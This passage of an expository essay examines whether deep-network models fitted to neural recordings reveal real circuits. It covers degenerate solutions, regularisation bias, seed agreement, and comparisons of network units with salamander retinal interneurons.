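If the inhibition took time to arrive, the feedback loop would affect the timing of the response. To account for this, a modeller could widen the class to include recurrent units, which receive input from the network's own recent activity. But a wider class may also bring back equivalences that the narrower one excluded. In a linear recurrent network, the units' activities at time t are h(t) = Mh(t − 1) + Bx(t), and the output is K · h(t). Replacing h with Ah, M with AMA^(−1), B with AB and K with A^(−T)K leaves the output unchanged at every moment for any invertible A. The class now contains the circuit with its inhibitory cell, along with every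 invertible mixture of that cell and its partner, and a modeller cannot tell from the output which of these is the circuit.

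## What limited data leaves open, and what repeated fits share

Because recordings are noisy and cover a limited set of stimuli, two models can make different predictions and still get practically the same score. More data can help tell such models apart, unlike models that are exactly equivalent, but researchers may need an impractical amount.

A rough calculation shows how much data it takes to distinguish two similar models. Suppose a cell fires an average of λ = 0.2 spikes in each 10-millisecond bin. One model is exactly right, and the other is off by δ = 0.01 spikes per bin, or 5 per cent. With Poisson noise, the right model's log-likelihood is higher by about Tδ²/(2λ) on average after T bins, and the standard deviation of this difference is about δ√(T/λ). In a one-minute test, the average difference is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.7, so the wrong model scores higher about one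 time in five. After 320 seconds, the average difference is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the wrong model scores higher only about one time in forty. But if the two models differ only during 1 per cent of the recording, reaching the same confidence takes almost nine hours. A mechanism that matters only for occasional stimuli can therefore be nearly undetectable from an overall score.

Two models can also score equally well when their predictions are very different. If a response is the sum of two independent signals with equal variance, a model that predicts only the first signal and a model that predicts only the second will each correlate with the response at 0.71, even though their predictions are uncorrelated with each other.

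Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found a milder version of this in human brain scans. They took several image-recognition networks, each in a trained version and a version with random weights, and used linear readouts to predict activity in the visual cortex of eight people who had viewed the same 515 images. Because each person saw the images repeatedly, the researchers could identify reproducible patterns of activity and measure how fully each network's predictions covered them. In 29 comparisons, the trained and random versions of a network had accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of the 29, their coverage differed by more than it did in 90 per cent of similarly matched pairs of human brains. Brain scans pool the activity of many neurons, so this result doesn't establish anything about individual cells, but it shows that two networks can be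 almost equally accurate and still make measurably different predictions.

### How a penalty picks the answer

When the stimuli leave several solutions open, the choice between them depends on the fitting procedure. For example, a linear cell's response might be modeled as k₁x₁ + k₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the contrasts of two image patches. If x₁ is exactly twice x₂ in every stimulus, and the real cell connects only to patch 2, with a weight of 2, then any weights satisfying 2k₁ + k₂ = 2 predict the responses perfectly.

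To choose among these pairs, a modeller might add a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares:

| Weights (k₁, k₂) | What they suggest | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), the real cell | Input from patch 2 only | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | Input from patch 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | Input from both patches | 1.2 | 0.8 |

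The L1 penalty selects (1, 0) and the L2 penalty selects (0.8, 0.4). Both favour patch 1 because its contrast varies more in the stimuli, so a smaller weight on it has the same effect as a larger weight on patch 2. This preference doesn't depend on the cell's connections. The real weights have the highest penalty of the three under both L1 and L2.

Leaving out the penalty doesn't help. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step fitting method, can only move the weights along directions that the stimuli contain, here (2, 1). If the weights start at (0, 0), they end at (0.8, 0.4). If they start at (0.3, −0.6), they end at (1.1, −0.2), and patch 2 seems to inhibit the cell. Modellers usually set the starting weights with a random number generator, which is initialised by a number called the seed. Without a penalty, a different seed can therefore give a different circuit with the same perfect score.

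Real stimuli are rarely so restrictive. Neighbouring patches of a natural image tend to have similar brightness, but one patch's brightness does not fully determine the other's, so the data contain some information about every weight. Where that information is weak, the penalty and the starting point still strongly influence the fitted weights.

Penalties are worth using because they often improve predictions for new stimuli. There may also be a biological argument for a particular penalty. For example, L1 would be favoured if a cell receives input from only a few of its neighbours. But modellers commonly choose the penalty strength that predicts best, and in the example above every candidate predicts equally well.

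### Spurious features in the best predictors

Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, gave an early demonstration of the problem, using simulated data whose source they knew. They represented the hidden state behind a neuron's firing as a single number x, which tends to settle in the valleys of a function Φ(x), called the potential, while random noise pushes it around. The neuron fires at random with an average rate f(x). These models describe the neuron's ongoing activity and have no stimulus, but the question of whether good prediction implies a correct mechanism applies to them too.

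Genkin and Engel generated spikes from a chosen potential and fitted a flexible potential to them by gradient descent. They supplied the correct f(x) and noise strength, so only the potential was unknown. A fitted potential is easy to plot beside the true one, whereas the hypothesis that a deep network's weights represent is generally unknown.

Partway through fitting, the fitted potential closely matched the true one, but as fitting continued it developed features that the true potential did not have. Performance on held-out data had levelled off by then, so the models along this plateau predicted new spikes almost equally well. The overfitted models could even generate spike trains whose basic statistics were virtually indistinguishable from those of the original. When the researchers drew fresh data at every step, to imitate an endless recording, they reliably recovered the true potential,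 so the extra features came mainly from the limited sample.

The usual safeguard is to keep the model that does best on held-out data. This was unreliable here because the held-out spikes are noisy too. Models on the plateau differ so little in real predictive power that chance can decide which scores best. The selected model matched the true potential in some simulated datasets but had spurious features in others. Standard regularisation did not fix this. Larger samples made spurious features less likely, but the risk remained substantial for realistic amounts of data.

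Their alternative was to fit the model to two samples of data and compare the results, because true features should recur in both, while features fitted to noise should differ. A feature may appear early in one fit and late in the other, so comparing the fits step by step would be misleading. Genkin and Engel instead compared potentials of equal complexity, which they defined as the negative entropy of the hidden state's trajectories. Potentials with more structure have higher complexity. The potentials from the two samples overlapped closely up to a certain complexity and diverged beyond it. The potential at this boundary closely matched the true one.

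They then applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where firing alternates between vigorous and faint episodes. The models that predicted best differed from one portion of the data to another. The models chosen for consistency had two valleys, which suggests that the cortex jumps between two semi-stable states rather than fluctuating around one. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* later used the same principle to select models of decision-making. The principle is harder to extend to deep networks because, as Genkin and Engel acknowledge, there is no suitable measure of a fitted network's complexity.

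### Similar scores in the mouse visual cortex

The clearest comparison of deep networks with similar scores comes from Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*. They fitted eight kinds of network, each from three seeds, to recordings from the primary visual cortex of three freely moving mice. Each network had an encoder that turned every video frame into 108 numbers, followed by a recurrent layer of 512 units and a separate readout for each mouse. Only the encoder's design varied. One encoder was a simple three-layer convolutional network, and the other seven were adapted from standard image-recognition designs such as ResNet and SqueezeNet.

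They then froze the networks and tested what information their internal activity contained. For the orientation test, they showed each encoder striped patterns and trained a linear classifier on its 108 outputs to sort the stripes into eight ranges of angle, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. They also tested whether a linear classifier could use the recurrent layer's activity to detect a faint target or identify the direction of moving dots.

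The simple convolutional network and SqueezeNet predicted the neurons about equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, and had similar scores for detecting the target, at 0.908 and 0.906. But the orientation classifier was right 77.6 per cent of the time with the convolutional encoder and only 61.4 per cent of the time with SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet's encoder also varied more from one fit to the next, since the standard deviation of its orientation score across seeds was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the convolutional network. AlexNet and RegNet predicted the neurons less well but about equally, with correlations of 0.458 and 0.461, yet their orientation scores were 40.5 and 60.1 per cent.

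Mixing the channels by an invertible matrix would not produce these differences. A linear classifier could undo the mixing by adjusting its weights, so the best achievable accuracy would be the same for both encoders. The encoders must therefore differ in what a linear readout can extract from them, unless the classifiers fitted poorly. The result doesn't show which encoder is closer to the mouse. Lima and colleagues state that they do not equate the networks' units with individual cortical neurons.

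Across the eight designs, better prediction went with better orientation decoding (r = 0.79) and better target detection (r = 0.88). The link with motion was weaker (r = 0.69, p = 0.06). Designs that predicted better also spread their internal activity over more dimensions, which brought them closer to published measurements of the mouse cortex, though none reached the mouse's values. These trends are fairly loose, since they come from only eight designs in one family. A low score is probably a good reason to distrust a network's internal parts, but large differences in those parts are still possible among networks that score well.

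Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, studied variation between fits of the same design. Their networks had shared channels and a separate set of readout weights for each neuron. Some researchers have proposed sorting neurons into functional types by the similarity of their readout weights. This is risky if the network has redundant channels. When two channels respond almost identically, a fit can put a neuron's weight on either one, so two neurons with the same function may have different readout weights.

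To test this, Turishcheva and colleagues fitted networks to responses from seven mice, using three seeds for each version. They sorted the neurons into groups, trying numbers of groups from 5 to 100, and checked whether different fits put the same neurons together. Their measure was the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of neurons that two groupings both place together and corrects for chance:

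adjusted index = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

It equals 1 when the groupings are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

An older type of readout that learns a spatial map for each neuron gave more consistent groups than a newer type that learns a single position, although the newer one predicted better. Strengthening the L1 penalty on the newer readout made the neurons look more neatly clustered in plots, but it did not make the groups more consistent across seeds, and predictions got worse. Someone who saw only one of these plots could easily mistake the effect of the penalty for evidence of cell types.

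Letting the strength of the penalty vary between neurons helped, as did removing redundant channels, about half of which could go without any loss in performance. Even then, agreement between fits on the groups was not very high, although their predictions correlated at roughly 0.8.

The fits also differed in some properties that physiologists routinely measure, such as how strongly a neuron prefers one orientation. These properties were more consistent across fits with the older readout. Strong penalties made the weights more orderly but flattened the predicted tuning curves, so the models described the neurons less accurately.

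### Interpreting the subspace

If individual channels are unreliable, an investigator can ask a less ambitious question: which stimulus dimensions does the model's prediction depend on? Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, answered it for the auditory cortex of ferrets. They played the animals thousands of short clips of natural sound and fitted a four-layer convolutional network to the neurons at each recording site. The method then has four steps:

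1. At each moment, compute the derivative of the predicted response with respect to every entry in the recent sound spectrogram (a map of sound energy over frequency and time). This gives a local filter, which describes how a small change in the sound would alter the prediction at that moment.
2. Collect the local filters from the whole recording and apply principal component analysis, which finds the few perpendicular directions that account for most of their variation.
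3. Keep enough directions to cover 90 per cent of the variation. This took seven on average.
4. Discard the original network and fit a small new one that receives only the sound's projections onto those directions.

The last step tested whether the subspace was sufficient. The new models' predictions had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.633 with the neurons' responses, compared with 0.650 for the full networks and 0.435 for LN models. A few dimensions were therefore nearly enough to match the full networks, provided the model could combine them nonlinearly.

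The first step works because of the chain rule. If the prediction depends on the stimulus only through n weighted sums, r = F(w₁ · x, …, w_n · x), its derivative is

∂r/∂x = (∂F/∂u₁)w₁ + … + (∂F/∂u_n)w_n

where u_j = w_j · x. Every local filter is a weighted sum of the w's, so it must lie in the subspace they span.

A subspace is safer to interpret than single filters because it comes from the derivative of the whole function. Networks that compute exactly the same function have the same local filters, however they divide the computation among their units. For example, an ON pathway, max(0, k · x), computes the same function as an OFF pathway plus a linear one, k · x + max(0, −k · x). When k · x is positive, the local filter is k in both versions. When k · x is negative, the local filter is zero in both, because the linear pathway's k cancels the OFF pathway's −k in the second version. Both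 versions therefore have the same subspace, although their units differ.

The individual directions from the second step are less trustworthy. Principal component analysis makes them perpendicular, so for an ON-OFF cell with overlapping filters it would return mixtures of the true filters, as other methods did in McFarland and colleagues' simulation. Nakamura and colleagues had the same concern about the response patterns in their brain scans, because single directions can rotate among nearly equivalent solutions. They therefore based their main comparisons on sets of directions.

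Limited data can also leave the subspace itself uncertain. In the two-patch example, the fitted weights (0.8, 0.4) and the real weights (0, 2) define different one-dimensional subspaces, because the stimuli never varied the patches independently. Models with nearly identical predictions can also have very different derivatives. Adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 1. Wingert and colleagues reduced this sort of noise by averaging the local filters over eight fits, each of which left out a different eighth of the data.

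They also compared neighbouring neurons, using a similarity index that is 1 when two neurons' subspaces overlap completely and 0 when they don't overlap at all. The median was 0.50 for neurons at the same site and 0.39 for neurons at different sites. Neurons at one site normally shared the network's early layers, which might have inflated the first figure. For this comparison, the researchers therefore fitted one network jointly to sites tested with the same sounds.

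Yet neighbours responded very differently over time, with a median correlation of only 0.09 between their recorded responses. The regions of a site's shared subspace where each neuron fired most were mostly small and scattered. At one site with 35 neurons, no more than seven of these regions overlapped at any point. Neighbouring neurons tend to depend on similar features of sound but respond to different combinations of them. A subspace match is therefore weak evidence about which cell a unit represents, since many cells with different responses may share much of the same subspace.

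Researchers who study language models have found the same pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 of them on the same activity from the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. The subspace spanned by these unstable features was still largely reproducible. In a simulation with known features, the autoencoders reliably recovered ordinary features individually. When 20 features shared a two-dimensional subspace, the autoencoders recovered the subspace but usually not the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable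 feature in a real language model. The level of instability also depended strongly on the method of enforcing sparsity. With an L1 penalty and a similar number of active features, only 0.3 per cent of the dictionary's features were unstable, but the autoencoder reconstructed the activity less accurately.

### What makes repeated fits agree

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied variation between solutions on a much larger scale. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the latest input on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking position from speed and direction. They did not fit the networks to neurons, so the results are only a guide to what might happen with encoding models.

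For each condition, the researchers trained 50 networks from different seeds to a similar level of error, then measured how much the networks varied in dynamics, weights and behaviour. For dynamics, they compared how internal activity evolved over time. For weights, they reordered the units to bring two networks' recurrent connections as close together as possible, then measured the remaining distance. For behaviour, they made the trials or delays longer than in training and measured how widely the networks' errors were spread.

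| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less | More | Less |
| Stronger feature learning | Less | More | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | Less | Less | Less |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal responses rather than reusing the random ones it started with. Larger networks normally do less of it, so Huang and colleagues held it constant when they varied network size. A low-rank penalty favours connections that a few dominant patterns can describe.

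Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike, which fits the idea that fewer mechanisms can meet stricter demands. Requiring encoding models to predict many neurons across varied stimuli might have the same effect, though this is speculative. Harder tasks also made the networks' weights less alike, so networks with similar dynamics don't necessarily have similar connections. The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone hoping to infer a circuit from a fitted network, because adding a penalty made the networks more alike in every respect without adding information to the task.

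### What agreement across seeds shows

Researchers often refit a network from several random seeds and treat units that recur across the fits as more credible. Refitting changes the starting weights, and sometimes the order of the training data, but keeps the same recording, architecture and penalty. Agreement between fits therefore measures how stable the fitting procedure is, and any bias the fits share remains.

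With an L2 penalty, every seed in the two-patch example leads to (0.8, 0.4). The fits are identical and predict perfectly, but they are all wrong about the cell, which has no connection to patch 1. Fits can also agree because the architecture lacks the right component. If a feedforward unit is used to model a cell with an inhibitory neighbour, every successful fit will find the same reduced slope, and none will include the neighbour. Similarly, every fit will omit neurons that were not recorded.

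Disagreement between seeds is more informative. If two seeds give equally good predictions but their channels differ by more than changes such as reordering and scaling, at most one set of channels can match the circuit, and we can't tell which from the prediction score. The data and the fitting procedure together have then not settled the mechanism. Units that stay the same across seeds have passed a test that others fail, so the test is worth running on any network that someone intends to interpret, including those fitted to the retina.

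Changing other parts of the procedure can expose other biases. In the two-patch example, switching from an L2 to an L1 penalty moves the answer from (0.8, 0.4) to (1, 0), which at least shows that the answer depended on the penalty. Fitting separate portions of the data, as Genkin and Engel did, helps remove features that come from noise, but it would not help here because patch 1 has twice the contrast of patch 2 in every portion. An experimenter would have to change the two patches independently to find out that the cell ignores patch 1.

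## Comparing a network's units with recorded retinal cells

Several fits to the same recording may share a bias, so a better test of a network's units needs data not used in the fitting. In the retina, researchers can get such data by recording from interneurons directly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this in the salamander and compared the recordings with the units of networks fitted only to ganglion cell responses. Their results are probably the strongest evidence so far that a fitted network's units can resemble real cells.

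### The network and its accuracy

The network has the same general design as the earlier one by McIntosh and colleagues, but it has eight kinds of unit in each of its two hidden layers instead of eight and sixteen. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose eight because it was the smallest number that gave nearly the best predictions.

The stimulus is a grid of 50 by 50 squares, each 50 micrometres wide on the retina. A first-layer unit filters a patch up to 750 micrometres across, over the previous 400 milliseconds. A second-layer unit combines first-layer activity from an area up to 550 micrometres across. Each layer has eight kinds of unit, each repeated across the image, which gives 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units in the first layer and 8 × 26 × 26 = 5,408 in the second. Every model ganglion cell has its own weight on each second-layer unit.

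The researchers showed natural scenes and white noise to each of three retinas, recorded the ganglion cells' responses, and fitted a separate network to each combination of retina and stimulus, six in all. The natural scenes were photographs that jittered slightly, as images do on a real eye, and jumped to a new view every second. The networks predicted the responses to both kinds of stimulus much better than LN models did, and also better than generalised linear models, which add feedback from the cell's own recent spikes.

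Their accuracy approached the reliability of the cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured this reliability by correlating a cell's average response in one set of repeats with its average in another, and they acknowledge that more repeats would have raised this limit.

### The interneuron test

The interneuron recordings came from other salamander retinas. The researchers put a fine electrode into one cell at a time and measured its voltage while showing the retina a checkerboard of random squares that changed every 33 milliseconds. They recorded 43 cells: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either.

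They then showed the checkerboard to the network and took each unit's signal after its filter but before its threshold. This matches the recordings, because an electrode in the body of a bipolar cell measures the voltage before the strong thresholding at the cell's terminal.

A cell recorded in another retina has no known position on the network's grid, so the researchers correlated each cell's voltage with all sixteen kinds of unit at every position. They chose the position with the largest correlation, positive or negative, and looked for the kind of unit that matched best. They searched each network separately, so each best match came from sixteen kinds of unit, not from all 96 in the six networks.

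Each interneuron correlated highly with a particular kind of unit, and only with those in a small region of the grid. The cells and units also had similar receptive fields, including the time courses of centre and surround, though the units had systematically stronger surrounds.

To find out how high a correlation to expect, the researchers compared the interneurons with one another. Two cells of the same type should respond alike, but each had seen a different part of the checkerboard. The researchers therefore fitted a separate model directly to each interneuron, lined up the stimulus, and correlated one cell's recording with another cell's model. By this measure, the best match between an interneuron and a unit was about as good as the best match between two interneurons.

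Studies of the visual cortex often predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many network units, which reveals little about any single unit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead compared single units with single cells, without any further fitting. The networks had not been trained on interneuron data, and those fitted to natural scenes had not been trained on checkerboards either. Many different sets of channels can produce the same predictions, so there was no guarantee that any unit would resemble a cell.

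### Other seeds, retinas and numbers of units

When the researchers refitted a network from different random seeds, its units responded similarly each time and matched the interneurons about equally well. The refits agreed more closely than those of Turishcheva and colleagues' networks for the mouse cortex, perhaps because eight kinds of unit per layer leave less room for redundant ones.

The units that best matched the interneurons also tended to have close counterparts in networks fitted to other retinas. This agreement is harder to dismiss than agreement across seeds, because the recordings came from different animals and different ganglion cells.

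As the researchers allowed the network more types of units, the ones that resembled interneurons appeared first. They take this as a sign that a network needs such units to predict ganglion cell responses well. They suggest that the units without a good match reflect real differences between retinas, since the fits varied so little from seed to seed. But a unit can be stable across seeds without corresponding to any cell.

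The architecture these networks share may itself make their units more likely to resemble retinal cells. To make a first-layer filter 15 squares wide, the researchers stacked seven filters, each 3 squares wide, and merged them into one after training. This improved the predictions, which they think was partly because it centred the filter's features. Stacking can easily produce a central bump. If all seven small filters were flat, for example, the merged filter would be close to a bell curve, which is roughly the shape of a receptive-field centre. A useful control would be to run the same search on an untrained network of the same design. If its units matched the interneurons nearly as well, the match would be due more to the architecture than to training on the ganglion cells.

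### What white noise leaves out

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested the networks on artificial stimuli that physiologists have used to discover particular retinal responses. The networks fitted to natural scenes reproduced seven of these responses. The networks fitted to white noise had the same architecture and the same amount of data, but did less well:

| Response | What ganglion cells do | Networks fitted to white noise |
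|---|---|---|
| Frequency doubling | Fire twice per cycle when a grating's bars keep swapping places | Similar to natural-scene networks |
| Motion anticipation | Shift their activity towards the leading edge of a moving bar | Slightly weaker |
| Motion reversal | Fire together when a moving bar turns back | Weaker |
| Polarity reversal | Switch briefly between preferring dark and preferring light | Weaker |
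| Contrast adaptation | Respond faster but less sensitively at high contrast | Much weaker; faster, but without the proper loss of sensitivity |
| Latency coding | Respond sooner to stronger flashes | Much weaker |
| Omitted stimulus response | Fire a burst when a flash is missing from a regular series | Largely absent |

Even the networks fitted to natural scenes lacked an eighth response, to an object that moves differently from its background. The researchers suspected the cause was that nothing in the jittering photographs moved independently. When they fitted new networks to responses to films of swimming fish, the networks did show the effect.

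An earlier version of the work, *Deep learning models reveal internal structure and diverse computations in the retina* (2018), made a sharper contrast in its abstract. It listed frequency doubling, motion anticipation and sensitivity to object motion among the phenomena that networks reproduced after fitting to natural scenes but not to white noise. The later results support this contrast for some phenomena, but frequency doubling was about the same in networks fitted to either stimulus.

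A network's units also depend on the stimulus used to fit it. In McIntosh and colleagues' networks, fitting to white noise produced first-layer filters with receptive fields about 200 micrometres wide. Fitting to natural scenes produced filters tuned to coarser and slower patterns, and required a more varied set of second-layer units. The retina's wiring was the same in both cases. Retinal cells adapt to the stimulus, so some of the difference may be biological. The rest must come from the fitting, which would mean that at least one of the two sets of filters describes the cells poorly.

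The interneuron test used a white-noise checkerboard, which limits what it can show about natural scenes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used an attribution method, which divides the network's output into contributions from its units, and found that white noise mostly engages one combination of first-layer units while natural scenes engage several. A unit might therefore match a cell closely during the checkerboard but not during a natural scene. On the other hand, the natural-scene networks were fitted to one type of stimulus and tested on another, which made the test harder to pass.

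### How much a high correlation shows

A rough calculation suggests that the matches are not simply luck, even with so many units to search. The highest correlation expected from n unrelated units over T independent moments is about √(2 ln n / T). The two hidden layers have 15,776 units in total, so even if the recording had only 1,000 independent moments, about half a minute of the checkerboard, the best match by luck would have a correlation of around 0.14. Matches by luck would also not tend to cluster in a small region of the grid.

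A more serious concern is that many interneurons may be easy to match. Before its threshold, a first-layer unit is just a linear filter. If the recorded cell is nearly linear too, its correlation with the unit in white noise is

correlation = (k · w) / (|k| |w|)

where k is the cell's filter and w is the unit's. This depends only on how similar the two filters look. If both are round, bell-shaped spots with the same centre and time course, and one is r times as wide as the other, the correlation is 2r/(1 + r²). A spot twice too wide still scores 0.8. Three spots with widths of 1, 2 and 4 are enough to match any spot between 0.71 and 5.66 wide with a correlation of at least 0.94. Differences in timing and surround would lower these figures, but a small set of ordinary-looking filters could clearly go a long way. Strongly nonlinear amacrine cells would be a harder test, and Maheswaranathan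 and colleagues say that it will take further work to establish which layer they resemble, or whether they need a third.

A network's units can also correlate highly with recorded interneurons when its circuit is wrong. For example, a ganglion cell's response might depend only on an ON channel, a, and not on an OFF channel, b. A network with units p = 2a + b and q = a + 2b can still predict that response perfectly. If a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, p has a correlation of 2/√5, or 0.89, with a, and q has the same correlation with b, so each unit would seem to match one interneuron. Yet q has a negative readout weight, which would suggest that the OFF interneuron inhibits the ganglion cell, when it has no effect on it. Silencing the OFF interneuron would expose the mistake, because the ganglion cell's response would not change.

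The ceiling for the comparison may also be too low. If only one of the 43 interneurons belonged to a certain type, its best match among the others would be a cell of a different type. Imperfections in the models fitted to the interneurons would lower the cell-to-cell correlations further. A unit that matches an interneuron as well as the best other interneuron does may therefore still be less similar to it than another cell of the same type would be.

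The sample is also skewed towards OFF cells. Most of the interneurons were OFF cells, which the researchers had recorded for other studies. They think this is probably why negative correlations were rarer between interneurons than between interneurons and units. Of the 26 ganglion cells reliable enough to analyse, 25 belonged to classes labelled OFF, although the 17 "fast OFF" cells among them respond to both brightening and darkening. There is therefore less evidence for ON units. This matters because the network's account of the omitted stimulus response relies on one.

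### Where the network differs from the retina

Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge the network's anatomical shortcomings. They do not claim that its first layer consists of bipolar cells and its second of amacrine cells, and some amacrine cells correlated highly with first-layer units.

A unit in the network can excite some of its targets and inhibit others. Retinal cells mostly do one or the other, with exceptions such as amacrine cells that inhibit through chemical synapses and excite through electrical ones. If each unit could only excite or only inhibit, the network would probably need more than eight types per layer. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this might bring the number of unit types closer to the number of anatomical cell types.

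The network also has no direct path from the first layer to the output, whereas bipolar cells connect directly to ganglion cells. Some second-layer units therefore probably just relay first-layer signals to the output. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reply that their analyses of particular responses concern the first layer, so they expect that adding a direct path would affect only conclusions about the second layer.

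Adding the direct path would make the network more realistic, but it would also make the ON/OFF swap possible for any second-layer unit, because the path could supply the linear term. The swap would not change the predictions, but every first-layer unit that had excited the second-layer unit would inhibit it, and vice versa. Restricting the signs of the connections would rule out some of these alternatives, so making both changes together would help.

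Finally, the network has no feedback, so it has no counterpart to horizontal cells acting back on photoreceptors or amacrine cells inhibiting one another. It also cannot reproduce anything that depends on more than the last 400 milliseconds. The same group has begun to model slower adaptation by including the biophysics of synapses.

### Subunits and bipolar cells in the same retina

Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017) had already compared inferred components with real cells in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, and they could check the components' positions as well as their responses. They recorded from a bipolar cell and many ganglion cells at the same time in the same salamander retina. Without using a deep network, they sought to divide each ganglion cell's receptive field into subunits and see whether any coincided with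 the bipolar cell.

The method looks for pixels that tend to agree with one another just before a spike. Suppose a ganglion cell has two subunits, one covering pixels 1 and 2 and the other covering pixels 3 and 4:

r = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₃ + x₄)

The stimulus (1, 1, −1, −1) activates the first subunit and gives a response of 2. The stimulus (1, −1, 1, −1) has the same number of bright and dark pixels but gives a response of 0, because a bright and a dark pixel cancel within each subunit. Spikes are therefore more frequent when pixels 1 and 2 have the same sign, or when pixels 3 and 4 do.

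Liu and colleagues showed the retina white noise and collected the 670 milliseconds of stimulus before each spike. They reduced each clip to a single spatial pattern by averaging over time, giving more weight to the moments that mattered most to the cell. They then arranged the patterns as the rows of a matrix S and looked for two smaller matrices with

S ≈ WM

where the rows of M are spatial modules and W contains the amount of each module in each pattern. The entries of M could not be negative, but those of W could. Liu and colleagues used 20 modules per cell. Some came out as compact spots and others looked like noise, so they kept as subunits the ones that were compact or had a strong effect on firing. In a simulated cell with five overlapping subunits, the method recovered all five.

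Forbidding negative entries in the modules removes some of the ambiguity between equivalent channels. Without this constraint, any invertible matrix could mix the modules, just as it can mix a network's channels. If the true modules are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the constraint rules out the rotated pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which has a negative entry. But it allows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which fit equally well because W can be adjusted to compensate. The constraint alone does not guarantee the right subunits, so the check against real cells was important.

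Liu and colleagues recorded 17 bipolar cells. For 9 of them, at least one ganglion cell had a subunit whose overlap with the bipolar cell's receptive field exceeded 0.5, and the best overlap was 0.86. Overlap means the shared area as a fraction of the total area covered. Two circles 100 micrometres wide would have an overlap of 0.5 if their centres were about 26 micrometres apart. To test whether such matches could arise by chance, the researchers randomly rotated the ganglion cells' receptive fields and shuffled their positions. The real overlaps were significantly larger than the randomised ones (p = 0.0068).

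The other eight bipolar cells had no matching subunit. Liu and colleagues expected some failures, because a ganglion cell does not receive input from every nearby bipolar cell. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means a single failure cannot count against the method, so the evidence rests on the comparison with chance.

Two further results support the inferred subunits. Liu and colleagues scrambled their model by swapping pixels between subunits while keeping each pixel's position in the image. The scrambled model still had a threshold for each subunit, but it predicted responses to white noise and natural photographs less well. They also found that different ganglion cells often had nearly identical subunits, as one would expect if the ganglion cells shared bipolar cells. For fast OFF cells, 69 pairs of subunits from different cells had an overlap above 0.5, compared with about 25 when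 the cells' positions were shuffled.

Because the bipolar and ganglion cells were neighbours in the same tissue, a subunit had to be in the right place to count as a match, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to allow a match at any position. However, the subunits describe much less of the circuit than the network does. The method detects only the centres of bipolar receptive fields, does not identify amacrine cells, and works only with white noise. *Accelerated spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization reveals coordinated ganglion cell subunit mosaics* later applied a new version of the method to the primate retina. Like the network comparison, Liu and colleagues' test measured similarity. They did not silence a bipolar cell to see whether the ganglion cell lost the matching subunit's contribution.

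### From matching units to a mechanism

Someone who wants to use the network to explain a retinal response needs an argument along these lines:

1. The network predicts ganglion cells almost as well as their variability allows.
2. Its units respond like recorded interneurons.
3. A network that worked differently from the retina would be unlikely to do both.
4. Units that respond like interneurons also affect the output as those interneurons do.
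5. So the retina produces the response in the same way as the network.

The first premise is well supported for the kinds of stimulus in the recordings, but prediction may be weaker evidence than it appears. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that a good score on a large collection of images does not test which features of the images produce it. They recommend experiments that vary one factor at a time to test a specific hypothesis. They criticize work on human object recognition, but the white-noise networks are a good example from the retina. These networks predicted responses to white noise well, and only specially designed stimuli showed how much they failed to capture.

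The second premise holds for many units, with the reservations about white noise and OFF cells. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to a common pattern of reasoning in studies that compare networks with brain scans or behaviour. Researchers reason that a model that does what the brain does should correlate with data from the brain, find the correlation, and infer that the model does what the brain does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a model that works differently might produce the same correlation.

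They illustrate this with two clocks that look identical from the outside, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Studying the first will not tell you how the second works. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared internal parts too, so their evidence is stronger than a match between outputs alone. But the insides of the two clocks might also correlate. Each needs a part that keeps track of the seconds, and these parts would change in step even though one is a wheel and the other is a circuit. Similarly, a unit and an interneuron might both signal local darkening because any system that predicts ganglion cell responses has to compute it somewhere.

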